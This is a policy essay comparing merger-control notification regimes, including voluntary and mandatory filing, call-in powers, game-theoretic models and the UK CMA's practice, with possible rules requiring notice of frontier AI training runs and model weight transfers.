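# Voluntary or mandatory notification of frontier AI training runs and model weight transfers: what merger control shows

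## What a notification rule does and what it would cover in AI

Under a notification rule, people tell a public authority about certain acts they plan, so that it can decide whether to examine them. Merger control, the part of competition law that deals with companies buying or joining one another, has used such rules for decades. More than 90 jurisdictions have some form of merger control, according to *Suspensory Effects of Merger Notifications and Gun Jumping* (2018), a background note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most of them require companies to report large deals in advance. In 2018 the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand were the only OECD members that left filing entirely to the companies, and Australia has since made it mandatory. Governments that want early warning of powerful AI systems can likewise require developers to report,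 or they can invite reports and keep the power to investigate what goes unreported.

### Why authorities want to hear first

Stopping a merger is usually easier than undoing one. Once two firms have combined, undoing the merger means separating their assets and business relationships, and no order can make each firm forget the confidential information it has seen. Customers also lose the benefit of competition while the case runs. Authorities do sometimes undo completed mergers. *Enforcement of Merger Control* (Cosnita-Langlais, 2015) cites the Tesco/Co-op case in the UK, where the Competition Commission found harm after completion and ordered a full reversal.

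An authority that reviews a merger after completion, though, can see how the market responded, whereas one that reviews it beforehand has to forecast. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022) counts this hindsight as an advantage both for establishing harm and for designing a remedy, but also records a consensus that the task gets harder the longer an authority waits. Early notice therefore gives an authority more options but less evidence. This trade-off is sharper in AI, because before training there is no model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) observes that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it.

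### From filing to decision

*Mergers* (2025), a guide from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), sets out a typical review. Before the review period starts, the companies explain who they are, what they sell and whom they compete with. The CMA then has 40 working days in phase 1 to decide whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition. If it thinks so, the companies get five working days to offer a remedy, such as selling part of the business. If they offer no acceptable remedy, the case goes to phase 2, where an independent group of three to five people has 24 weeks, extendable by eight, to reach a decision under a stricter legal test. The group can clear the merger, attach conditions or, as a last resort, block or unwind it. The European Union's process is similar, with 25 working days for the first phase and 90 for the second.

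Few notified mergers go beyond an initial review. Cosnita-Langlais counts 5,742 notifications to the European Commission between 1990 and January 2015, of which 228 (just under 4 per cent) led to an in-depth investigation. In the United States, the Justice Department opened investigations into 682 (4.6 per cent) of the 14,885 deals notified over ten fiscal years.

These figures surely reflect some over-capture, meaning that some companies had to file when a better threshold would have spared them. But the figures would look the same if the rule had deterred companies from pursuing their worst deals, so the counts alone cannot separate over-capture from successful deterrence. They do show that filing serves mainly to sort deals. This sorting is expensive. A 2004 survey that Cosnita-Langlais cites put the average outside cost, mostly advisers and fees, at about €540,000 per filing.

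### What "voluntary" and "mandatory" leave open

In a voluntary regime, companies have no duty to notify, but the authority may still investigate what nobody notified. In a mandatory regime, companies must notify anything above a set threshold and face penalties if they do not. Whether they must then wait is a separate choice, as the arrangements the OECD described in 2018 show. A suspensory rule forbids them to complete the act until the authority has cleared it or a fixed period has ended.

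| Jurisdiction | Duty to file | Duty to wait |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, above a threshold | Until clearance or the end of the Commission's deadline |
| United States | Yes, above a threshold | 30 days, plus 30 more if the agencies demand further information |
| Japan | Yes, above a threshold | 30 days, even if the review is still running |
| Mexico | Yes, above a threshold | Only if the authority orders it within ten days of filing |
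| Italy | Yes, above a threshold | None, unless the authority orders a halt during an in-depth review |
| United Kingdom | No | None by default; the authority can impose one case by case |

Of the countries in the last two rows, Italy lets a company that has filed close its deal before the authority finishes its initial review, while Britain can place a company that has not filed under an interim order, which keeps things as they are while an investigation runs. Filing in Britain is voluntary, but the investigation is as compulsory as anywhere else. In October 2026 the CMA temporarily barred BT from combining its operations with those of TalkTalk, a smaller broadband provider, during a £400 million rescue deal, according to Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*. The government later let the deal through, as reported in Law360's *Virgin Media Owners Ask CMA To Revisit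 UK Fiber Biz Deal*. Law360's *CMA Raises Concerns Over Retail Co-Op Deal* reports that a month before the BT order, the CMA found that an already completed merger of two retail co-operatives could harm competition in groceries and funerals.

This is possible because the authority has a call-in power, which lets it open an investigation, on its own initiative, into a deal that nobody notified. A mandatory regime can have this power too, for deals below its threshold. The International Competition Network (ICN), through which competition authorities agree on good practice, calls this "residual jurisdiction" and recommends steps to limit the uncertainty it creates. These include setting a time limit, counted from the deal's completion, after which the authority can no longer intervene, and letting companies file voluntarily if they want to know whether it will.

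The appropriate threshold depends on whether filing is mandatory or voluntary. Where it is mandatory, the ICN says the test should use only things a company can count, such as sales or assets. It rejects market share because that depends on contestable judgements about where a market begins and ends. One of the UK's tests is nonetheless based on share, and is met if the merged firm would supply over 25 per cent of some good or service. This is less of a problem in the UK than in most regimes because filing is voluntary there, so a company that misjudges its share isn't fined for failing to file. A government that makes AI notification mandatory will have the same reason to choose a countable threshold, even if a vaguer test would describe the danger better.

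Companies can be penalised for breaching the notification procedure, whatever the merits of the deal. In 2009 the European Commission fined the energy company Electrabel €20 million for notifying its acquisition of a French power producer too late, although the Commission had cleared the deal. The duty to notify depended on gaining control, and it was unclear when that had happened. Electrabel notified in 2008, but the Commission decided that it had gained control in 2003, with just under 48 per cent of the votes, because the other shareholders were too scattered to outvote it.

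Whether a notification rule needs a filing deadline depends on whether companies have a duty to wait for clearance. Companies that cannot close a deal until it is cleared already have an incentive to file promptly, so the ICN advises against setting them a deadline. Without a duty to wait, that incentive disappears, and the rule needs a deadline that runs from a clearly defined event.

### Training runs, compute and weights

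A modern AI model consists mostly of a large set of numbers called weights, which start close to random. During training, computers feed the model data, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this an enormous number of times. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. A training run is the whole computation that produces or substantially improves a model, including the later stages.

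Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which measure the amount of work, not its speed. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Several laws and proposals set their threshold at 10^26, five times as much. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they do 2 × 10^19 per second, and reach 10^26 after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. They pass 10^25 on the sixth day. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is much of why compute is appealing as a trigger for notice.

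After training, a model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, without the original developer's help or knowledge. A notification rule that covered only training would leave this gap, so weight transfers should be considered too.

### The moments at which notice could fall

A merger has one obvious moment for notice, between agreement and completion. An AI model has at least five.

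The earliest point for notification is before training, when the authority can still influence how the developer trains and secures the model, or whether it goes ahead. Belfield proposes that companies first report planned frontier runs, meaning those larger than any before. Under this proposal, regulators would later demand a risk assessment, and each run might eventually need their approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments do. A 2024 Californian bill that never became law would also have imposed duties that applied "before beginning to initially train", according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). It is hard to say when a plan is firm enough to report. For mergers, the ICN's answer is to look for evidence of a good-faith intention to proceed, such as a letter of intent. For a training run, the equivalent might be an internal budget approval or a reservation of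 chips.

Notice could instead be due when training crosses a compute threshold. The EU does roughly this. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes a duty to notify within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP. This trigger is precise, but its usefulness depends on the size of the run. In the example above, the two weeks would end on day 20 of 58, so the authority would be notified while training was still under way. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, notice of a run that stopped just past the threshold could arrive after training had finished.

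A third possibility is notice before internal use. Developers use new models in their own research and engineering before releasing them, and the gap between internal and public models can be wide. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that the November model scored well above the strongest one on sale. An authority notified only of releases would not have known about any of the three.

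Notice before release comes when there is a finished model to test. At that stage, the UK's AI Security Institute already tests models by agreement with developers and without a statutory mandate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). This voluntary practice differs from the UK's merger regime, where voluntary filing is backed by compulsory powers of investigation. Any argument for voluntary AI notification that relies on the merger regime therefore has to take those powers into account.

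The final kind of notice comes before a developer transfers the weights by sale, licence or publication. This may be the last point at which an authority can act on the developer alone, because afterwards someone else has a copy.

### How far the comparison holds

The case for borrowing from merger control is that both kinds of notification rule deal with a discrete, costly act by a known firm. Belfield, writing in 2024, called a frontier training run "a significant, expensive and lengthy undertaking", which a company plans and checks internally long before it begins. Only five to ten companies could afford one, each once or twice a year, so an authority could read every notification carefully. A negotiated licence for a model's weights also fits this description fairly well. Publishing the weights fits it less well because putting a file online costs almost nothing, although the firm and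 the moment are still identifiable.

Three differences could spoil the comparison. The first is that training runs are less visible than mergers, and an authority cannot call in a case it does not know about. Customers and rivals tend to hear about mergers and complain, and the CMA employs staff to scan public sources for unreported deals. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". A legal duty to notify does not solve this by itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed the relevant runs or reported their compute accurately.

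A developer can pause a training run, lock the weights away or delete them, and if no copy has left its control, it loses only time and money. In that respect a training run is easier to undo than a merger. But weights can be stolen, which Belfield gives as one reason not to wait until a model's abilities are known. Weights can also be published. Merger authorities use interim orders to keep the "eggs unscrambled", in the OECD's phrase, but no such order can recall published weights once others have downloaded them.

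These two differences suggest that different acts need different rules. Regulators can still stop an internal training run, though it is hard to detect. They will notice a public release but can't reverse it. They may be unable to detect or reverse a private transfer of weights, so a regime that relies on calling in cases for review afterwards suits these transfers least.

The third difference is how well the threshold tracks harm. Merger thresholds are crude because a size test sends harmless large deals to review and lets harmful small ones through. Cosnita-Langlais attributes this error to size being easier to verify than competitive risk. Compute thresholds have the same defect, and the relationship between compute and capability also changes quickly. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, pre-training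 made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and it predicted capability reasonably well. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from training on other models' output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that better algorithms will let dangerous runs use less and less compute. It still supports restricting large runs, because such a limit may be easier to agree on and check than a more exact one.

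This has begun to matter for the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California and New York both use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often much less, as 机器之心 reported. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there replied that, since McCandlish wrote "most", the largest models could still have used more. Even so, a notification rule with a 10^26 threshold would have missed several of the models it was presumably meant to cover.

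Other measures are available, but none is obviously better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values the measure for research but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.

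## Choosing between voluntary and mandatory notice: the incentives

A notification rule gives early warning only if companies file. In a voluntary regime, a company files when it expects to do better by filing than by keeping quiet. A mandatory regime adds a fine to this calculation, but a company can still break the rule and hope that nobody notices. Economists have modelled the choice for mergers, and their answers depend mostly on how likely the authority is to find an unreported deal and what it can then do about it.

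### When filing pays

Suppose a deal is worth B to the company planning it. If the company files, it loses c to advisers' fees and delay, and review blocks the deal with probability r. Its expected gain from filing is therefore (1 − r)B − c.

If the company doesn't file, the authority finds out with probability d. A company that escapes detection keeps all of B. One that the authority catches goes through the same review, with the same risk of a block. Instead of c it pays k, the larger cost of a call-in once the deal is under way, plus F, the fine for not filing, which is zero in a purely voluntary regime. Its average result is B − d(rB + k + F). Filing gives the better result when

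d > (rB + c) / (rB + k + F)

The top of the fraction is what the company expects to lose by filing, and the bottom is what it expects to lose if the authority catches it. In the invented figures below, c is 2 million and k is 20 million.

| Deal | Company files, with no fine, once d passes | Company files, with a fine of 100, once d passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (r = 0) | 10% | 2% |
| Harmful (B = 60, r = 0.5) | 64% | 21% |
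| Harmful and ten times larger (B = 600, r = 0.5) | 94% | 72% |

Companies with harmless deals file first, because they have nothing to fear from review, and filing costs little and protects them against a call-in. At a detection rate of 30 per cent, an authority that couldn't fine anyone would receive filings for the harmless deals but none of the harmful ones. It might take the number of filings as a sign that the regime was working.

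At that detection rate, a fine of 100 would lead the company with the smaller harmful deal to file. A costlier call-in would have much the same effect. If k were 100 and there were no fine, the company would file once the detection rate passed 25 per cent. An interim order makes a call-in costlier, so it also gives the next company a reason to file. But a fine or a costlier call-in would give companies with harmless deals even more reason to file, which would increase over-capture.

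European competition law had a similar problem with agreements between competitors, which companies notified to the European Commission under a 1962 regulation. By the Commission's count, notification alone led to only nine prohibitions in 37 years, and the flow of mostly harmless files distracted it from serious infringements that nobody had notified. In 2003, the EU switched to checking agreements after the fact (Ottaviani and Wickelgren 2011, *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*).

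The order in which companies file can reverse, though, because authorities look harder at some deals than others. If an authority would find 70 per cent of unreported harmful deals but only 5 per cent of harmless ones, only the company with the smaller harmful deal would file without a fine. The chance of an early settlement would give that company more reason to file. If it could file and keep its deal in return for concessions worth 15, instead of facing an expected loss of 30, it would file once the chance of detection passed 34 per cent.

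### Why a filing is a signal

The formula takes the detection rate as given, but an authority decides how hard to look for unreported deals, and its decision depends on which companies it thinks have not notified. *Compulsory or Voluntary Pre-merger Notification?* (Choe and Shekhar, 2009; journal version 2010) models this as a game between the merging companies and a regulator. Each deal brings the companies either a large or a small gain, and is either good or bad for the public. The companies know which kind of deal they have, but the regulator knows only how common each kind is.

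1. The companies decide whether to notify, which costs them money and time.
2. If they notify, the regulator reviews the deal and learns what kind it is. It either clears the deal or raises concerns. If it raises concerns, the companies can give up part of their gain in a negotiated remedy, go ahead and face a court, or withdraw.
3. If they don't notify, they complete the deal, and the regulator decides whether to investigate. An investigation also reveals the truth, but it costs more than reviewing a notified deal because the companies haven't supplied the information.
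4. After investigating, the regulator leaves the deal alone or goes to court. It is now too late for a negotiated remedy, so the companies must either fight the case or give up the deal and pay a penalty.

Choe and Shekhar solve the game backwards, working out what each side would do at the last step and then at the one before. The results for the four kinds of deal are these:

| Deal | Mandatory notice | Voluntary notice |
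|---|---|---|
| Harmless, large gain | Regulator clears it | Companies don't file; regulator clears it if it investigates |
| Harmless, small gain | Companies make concessions | Companies don't file; regulator clears it if it investigates |
| Harmful, large gain | Companies fight in court | Companies don't file; they fight in court if the regulator investigates |
| Harmful, small gain | Companies make concessions | Companies sometimes file and make concessions; if they don't file and the regulator investigates, they give up the deal |

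Companies with harmless deals have no reason to file, because an investigation would clear them and, in this model, cost them nothing. If they had to file, those with small gains would even make concessions, since the regulator prefers any concession to none and they would rather concede than go to court. Companies with a large gain and a harmful deal don't file either, because they intend to fight anyway and may never have to if they don't notify the regulator.

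That leaves companies with a small gain and a harmful deal, which would rather accept a remedy than lose everything. If the regulator investigated every unreported deal, all these companies would file. The deals that remained unreported would be mostly harmless, and the regulator would be wasting its money investigating them. If it never investigated, none of these companies would file, and the unreported deals might then do enough harm to make investigating worthwhile.

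When the harm is moderate relative to the cost of investigating, the only stable outcome is what game theorists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium. The regulator investigates just enough unreported deals that these companies do equally well by filing or not. Some of them file and some don't, in proportions that make investigating exactly worth its cost. If harmful deals do enough damage, the regulator investigates every unreported deal and all these companies file. If they do very little, it investigates none and nobody files.

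The fraction of unreported deals that the regulator investigates equals what the companies lose by filing divided by what they lose if caught, the same form as the filing condition above. In Choe and Shekhar's example, the deal is worth $2 million, a remedy takes half of that, filing costs $0.6 million and the penalty is $6 million. The companies therefore lose $1.6 million by filing and $8 million if caught, so the regulator investigates 20 per cent of unreported deals. A higher penalty would lower this percentage and save the regulator effort, but it wouldn't make more companies file, because the share that file depends on the harm and on the regulator's costs.

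In this game, only companies that fear a challenge have a reason to file, so the regulator can treat filing as a signal, concentrate on reported deals and merely sample the rest. Companies with harmless deals save the cost of filing. Under mandatory notice every company files, so the regulator learns nothing from the fact that a company has filed.

Choe and Shekhar estimate that voluntary notice saves $617,000 per merger, of which $576,000 is the companies' filing costs. The idea is sound, but the figure is unreliable. They estimate the cost of an investigation at $5,000 but use $50,000 in the calculation. With the lower figure, under their formulas the regulator would investigate every unreported deal. The example also breaks the model's condition that the share of the gain taken by a remedy must exceed the probability of losing in court, since they set the share at 50 per cent and the probability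 at 97 per cent.

The equilibrium depends on what the regulator cares about. In an earlier version of the paper, Choe and Shekhar (2006) assumed that the regulator keeps the penalties it wins, and found an equilibrium in which every company that would make a small gain from a harmful deal files notice.

Voluntary notice could save frontier AI companies only a small amount. Belfield's estimate of the number of frontier training runs implies at most about 20 filings a year. Even if each cost as much as the average merger filing, €540,000, the whole industry would pay about €11 million a year. The saving would be a stronger argument for voluntary notice if a mandatory rule caught thousands of harmless cases, as it might if a government set the compute threshold low.

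### Evidence from Australia

Choe and Shekhar compared their theory with 850 mergers that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) considered between January 1996 and June 2002, when filing was voluntary. The companies had notified 547 of them, and the ACCC learned of the remaining 303 from other sources. It objected to 48 of the notified mergers (8.8 per cent) and 8 of the rest (2.6 per cent).

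A notified deal was more than three times as likely to raise concerns as one that wasn't notified, which fits the idea that filing is a signal. But the signal was weak. In the model every company that files ends up making concessions, whereas 91 per cent of the notified deals drew no objection. The most likely reason is that an investigation does burden a company even if its deal is harmless, so some companies file as a precaution. Choe and Shekhar suggest this too, noting that the ACCC's guidelines were unclear and that companies may have wanted to be cautious. Filing doesn't seem to have delayed deals much, since notified deals took 72 days to complete on average and the others took 66.

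These data also cover only deals that the ACCC considered, so they leave out any harmful merger that it never heard about, which is the kind that matters most.

Choe and Shekhar used share prices to test whether companies that filed had less to gain from their deals than companies that didn't. For each listed company, they used about 255 days of prices, ending 15 days before the deal became public, to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market. They treated any unusual movement around the announcement as investors' estimate of what the deal was worth to the company.

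Over the five days around the announcement, shares in 148 companies with notified deals rose 5.3 per cent more than expected, while shares in 50 companies with unreported deals rose 7.6 per cent more than expected. That difference could easily be chance. Among deals to which the ACCC didn't object, the gap was wider, with gains of 4.1 per cent for notified deals and 7.9 per cent for unreported ones. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, but it was statistically significant on only one of two tests, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The theory also predicts large gains for companies that avoid filing and then face a challenge, but shares in the only such company in the sample fell 7.8 per cent.

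Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because share prices already reflect what investors expect the regulator to do, as well as the cost and delay of filing. Share prices also measure only what the companies gain, and Choe and Shekhar had no measure of harm to the public, so their test can't show whether Australia's voluntary regime let through worse mergers than a mandatory one would have.

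A later article, *Compulsory v. Voluntary Merger Notification Mechanism*, argues from China's experience that voluntary notice might suit newer authorities better. China's mandatory regime blocks or modifies an extremely small share of deals and strains the authority's limited staff. The strain on staff is a stronger argument for voluntary notice than the low rate of intervention, which could also result from deterrence.

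### Why capped fines favour a mixed system

In *Optimal pre-merger notification mechanisms*, a 2009 World Bank working paper, Gonzalez and Benitez start from a similar model but distinguish between what an authority can observe and what it can prove. Anyone can verify the size of a deal. An authority may also have good reason to think a deal is risky, perhaps from conversations with customers, but be unable to prove it in court. A mandatory threshold has to use something provable, so in their model it can depend only on size, even if size is a crude guide to risk.

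A voluntary regime has two informational advantages over such a threshold. The authority can choose which unreported deals to investigate using everything it knows, including what it can't prove. A company's decision whether to file also reveals something about its deal before the authority spends anything on a review. In the best case of the model, as Cosnita-Langlais describes it, companies report every harmful deal and no harmless ones, and the authority investigates some unreported deals so that companies keep doing this.

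The choice between voluntary and mandatory notice depends on fines. Gonzalez and Benitez consider a voluntary regime that, unlike Britain's, fines companies that should have filed but didn't. They find that if the law caps the fine too low to make companies with harmful deals come forward, the best system is a mixed one, with voluntary notice for small deals and mandatory notice for large ones.

In the table of invented figures, a company whose deal is ten times larger has ten times as much to lose from review, but the capped fine stays at 100, so the detection rate needed to make it file rises from 21 to 72 per cent. To reach that rate, an authority would have to find and investigate most of the large unreported deals anyway, so it may as well require all of them to file. Gonzalez and Benitez also assume that size magnifies a merger's effect on the public, good or bad, so missing a large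 harmful one would do more damage.

Mandatory notice also makes a breach easier to prove. Under the voluntary regime, the authority must show that a company's deal was harmful before it can fine the company. Under a size threshold, it only has to show that the deal was large enough and that the company didn't file. This makes the fine more certain, even if the cap prevents it from being larger.

The cap can keep a fine small relative to the deal. In 2023 the European Commission fined Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, €432 million for completing its purchase of GRAIL, which develops cancer tests, without approval. This was 10 per cent of Illumina's global revenue, the most the law allowed, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). The deal was worth $8 billion, according to Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to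 firms completing merger without approval*, so the fine, the largest ever for this kind of breach, was only about a twentieth of the price.

In AI, the equivalent mixed system would require notice of training runs above a compute threshold and leave smaller runs to voluntary notice backed by a call-in power. This assumes that danger grows with compute, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. The law would also need to set fines in proportion to what a developer stands to gain, because fines capped at a fixed sum would deter less as frontier models became more valuable.

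Gonzalez and Benitez also find that remedies strengthen the case for voluntary notice, because a company is more willing to file when it can hope to save most of its deal. This argument depends on remedies working, and Cosnita-Langlais points out that reviews commissioned by the American and European authorities cast doubt on how well merger remedies work. The doubt may be greater for AI, since there is less experience in judging which safeguards make a risky training run acceptable.

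### How well the assumptions hold

These models assume that companies weigh costs and probabilities, as Illumina apparently did. According to the law firm Willkie (2023), the Commission found that Illumina had compared the likely fine with the fee it would owe if the deal fell through, which JD Supra, a legal news site, puts at $300 million. Illumina then completed the purchase while the Commission was still investigating. The Commission withdrew the fine in 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal, but the case still shows that a company can calculate carefully and decide to break the rule.

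Other companies may be just as rational but badly informed. They act on the detection rate they expect, and a company that has never seen the authority call in a case can only guess at that rate. An authority in a new field might therefore benefit from investigating an unreported case early and publicising it.

The assumption that a block takes away the whole gain is less safe. A company that completes its deal first can profit until someone makes it stop, and the Commission found that Illumina had considered the profits it could make even if it later had to sell GRAIL. Before the United States introduced mandatory notice in 1976, merging companies had a similar reason to drag out court cases, according to a 1991 study by Johnson and Parkman that Cosnita-Langlais summarises. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite several studies of the same period that found that orders to break up merged companies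 did little to restore competition.

Keeping part of the gain after a block makes voluntary filing less attractive to the companies an authority wants to hear from. If the company with the smaller harmful deal kept half its gain, then without a fine it would file only if the chance of detection exceeded 91 per cent, up from 64 per cent. Publishing model weights is the extreme case because it cannot be reversed.

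Choe and Shekhar, like Gonzalez and Benitez, assume a fixed set of planned deals. Johnson and Parkman instead let companies decide whether to merge at all. They argue that mandatory notice discourages some of the worst deals, because companies can no longer count on years of profit while a court case runs. Cosnita-Langlais concludes that voluntary notice suits an authority that mainly wants companies to identify and fix their own problem deals, while mandatory notice suits one that wants to stop companies from attempting such deals. The deterrent effect of merger control in practice is hard to measure.

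The authority's behaviour is perhaps the weakest point. In Gonzalez and Benitez's best case, the authority commits to investigating a certain share of unreported deals. If this works, companies report all the harmful deals and every investigation of an unreported one finds nothing. An authority short of money will then be tempted to stop looking. Companies will expect that, and those with harmful deals will stop filing. In Choe and Shekhar's model, the regulator makes no such commitment and investigates only when it is worth the cost, so some harmful deals go unreported.

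An authority that finds a harmful merger may still leave it in place. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the authority undoes a merger only if the harm still to come exceeds the cost of separating the companies. A company could therefore protect a harmful merger by making it expensive to undo.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that an authority may sometimes do better by promising not to intervene later. Some mergers are good for the public on average but are profitable for the company mainly if they turn out to weaken competition. If the company expects the authority to undo the merger in that case, it won't go ahead, and the public loses the likely benefit. A time limit on the call-in power is one way to make this promise.

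An authority has to convince companies that it will search hard for unreported deals, but only for a limited time. A permanent team with its own budget makes the threat of a search more believable, because the authority has already paid for the team and would save less by dropping the search.

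## Running a voluntary regime: how the UK finds and calls in mergers

The UK relies on a small team, which works mostly by reading the news, to convince companies that the authority will find unreported deals.

### From news alert to enquiry letter

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, companies don't have to report a merger, but the CMA must send any merger that fails the phase 1 test to phase 2, whether or not the companies reported it. To do this, the CMA needs to know which deals exist, so section 5 of the Act gives it the function of gathering information about mergers. The CMA calls this work mergers intelligence and, in its guidance, describes tracking merger activity as a duty (CMA, 2025).

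*The Decision to Investigate Mergers in the United Kingdom's Voluntary Regime* (Chisholm and Heideman, 2017) gives the fullest account of this work. Both authors had chaired the committee that decides which deals to call in, so they knew the procedure firsthand but also had some interest in showing that it works. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which ran phase 1 before the CMA existed, set up a dedicated team in 2008. By 2017 the team had two full-time members, who searched news alerts, deal databases and the trade press. These sources could produce 500 to 1,000 leads a day, from which the team typically picked 15 to 20 for closer examination. If two drug companies were merging, the team would list the medicines each sold or was developing, the conditions they treated and the rival products. For two retail chains, it would look for competing stores nearby, using the catchment areas from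 earlier cases.

Customers, competitors and employees can also complain about a merger, but the CMA received only a few dozen complaints a year, and few call-ins began with a complaint. Chisholm and Heideman suggest that many customers never learn that a merger has happened, for instance because the companies keep trading under separate names. The team therefore finds most deals through public announcements.

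Some companies stay silent to escape scrutiny or to save the filing fee, which was between £40,000 and £160,000 in 2017. Others misjudge their own deal or have never heard of merger control. A fine for not filing would have little effect on a company that doesn't know the rule exists, but a search can still find its merger.

For years the OFT relied on public information, complaints and other agencies when choosing cases. It feared that questioning the merging companies would in effect open an investigation, obliging it to invite comments and publish a reasoned decision. As a result, it often called in mergers outside its jurisdiction, which made up 37 per cent of called-in cases in 2011/12. After a review in 2012, it began asking companies a few questions before calling a case in, and the CMA widened the practice in 2016. In 2015/16 only one called-in case fell outside the CMA's jurisdiction.

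Since 2016, companies that don't intend to notify a merger have also been able to send the CMA a briefing paper of up to five pages explaining why. The CMA charges no fee for this, but generally won't consider a paper until the companies have signed a merger agreement. If the CMA is satisfied, it replies, usually within weeks, that it has no further questions at this stage. This reply doesn't clear the deal, and the CMA can still call it in until the time limit for doing so expires.

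Chisholm and Heideman warned that this shortcut could let the CMA in effect clear a merger without hearing from customers or competitors, who might not even know that a paper existed. They recommended that the CMA refuse papers about deals that weren't yet public, tell complainants when it decides not to investigate, and publish figures on the papers it receives. The CMA has since begun to publish such figures.

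A committee chaired by a director of mergers meets weekly to consider the team's findings. It asks whether there is a reasonable chance that the deal will meet the test for phase 2. The standard is deliberately low because the committee is deciding only whether to look into the deal. It considers whether the CMA has jurisdiction, whether there are signs of harm and whether the markets are large enough to justify the expense, and strength on one point can offset doubt on another. The law doesn't allow it to turn down a case because staff are busy. Chisholm and Heideman admit that members sometimes feel pressure to do so anyway, and suggest a chair from outside the mergers group.

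If the committee decides to call in a deal that hasn't closed, the CMA typically gives the companies the option of notifying it. Otherwise it sends an enquiry letter, a long questionnaire that the companies must answer if the deal has already closed. They usually have two weeks to reply, but only two working days to provide the basic facts that the CMA needs before it can order them to stay separate. The CMA tends to learn less from these companies than from those that notify. Some lack the resources to reply fully, and others resent the investigation. When Chisholm and Heideman wrote, neither the CMA nor its predecessors had fined a company for an inadequate answer to an enquiry letter.

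### The four-month limit

The CMA loses its power over a completed merger after four months. If the companies kept the deal quiet, the four months start only when the material facts become public or someone tells the CMA, whichever happens first. The CMA normally expects coverage in the national or trade press as well as a prominent press release on the buyer's website, so a line in a local newspaper may not be enough. It cites as examples of inadequate publicity its 2023 cases on IVC and Medivet, veterinary chains that had each bought several independent practices.

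This rule removes much of the advantage of secrecy. Tesco bought a shop called Brian Ford's Discount Store in 2003. The press did not report the purchase until June 2008, but the OFT was still able to rule on it that December.

Once the four-month clock has started, though, the CMA has little time. Chisholm and Heideman report that in 2015/16 an average of 43 working days passed between completion and the enquiry letter. Four months contain about 85 working days. If the clock started at completion and the companies took two weeks to reply, the CMA would have had roughly 30 working days left for a phase 1 review that is supposed to last up to 40. The CMA can extend the four months by 20 days if the companies agree. They usually do, because refusing risks a phase 2 investigation that a fuller phase 1 review might have avoided.

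Parliament accidentally made this problem worse. Before 2014, the OFT could ask for information with a deadline as short as a day and stop the clock when the companies missed it. The 2014 reform let the CMA compel answers and fine companies that withheld them, but a deadline backed by fines has to be reasonable, so the clock now runs while companies prepare their replies. According to Chisholm and Heideman, the CMA became very reluctant to call in deals near the end of the period, which gave companies more reason to risk not filing. A new call-in power could avoid this by stopping the clock when the authority sends its first compulsory questions.

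### Which deals the CMA can reach

The CMA can investigate a merger only if it meets one of the three tests in the table. The first and third took their present form on 1 January 2025, when the turnover threshold rose from £70 million, according to Burges Salmon's *Recent developments in the UK merger control and antitrust regimes*. The figures for the hybrid test come from Davis Polk's *CMA merger control*.

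| Test | What the deal must involve |
|---|---|
| Turnover | A target with UK turnover above £100 million |
| Share of supply | Companies that overlap and together supply over 25 per cent of some good or service in the UK, or a substantial part of it |
| Hybrid | One company with at least a 33 per cent share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and another with a link to the UK |

Deals in which each company has UK turnover below £10 million are exempt, as Davis Polk (2025) explain.

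Share of supply differs from market share because the CMA doesn't have to define an economic market. It needs only a reasonable description of what the companies supply, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) says gives it significant discretion. The Act also counts as a merger any arrangement that gives one company "material influence" over another, even without a majority stake. This lets the CMA examine looser ties such as Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which it found did not qualify as a merger.

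This flexibility lets the CMA reach a small target that could become an important rival, which a turnover test would miss. But it also leaves companies unsure whether they are within the CMA's reach. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advises merging companies, complains of significant uncertainty about both concepts in its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*. When ministers announced the hybrid test in 2022, they said they expected the CMA to apply its existing thresholds "more predictably" once the new test was available, as Slaughter and May noted.

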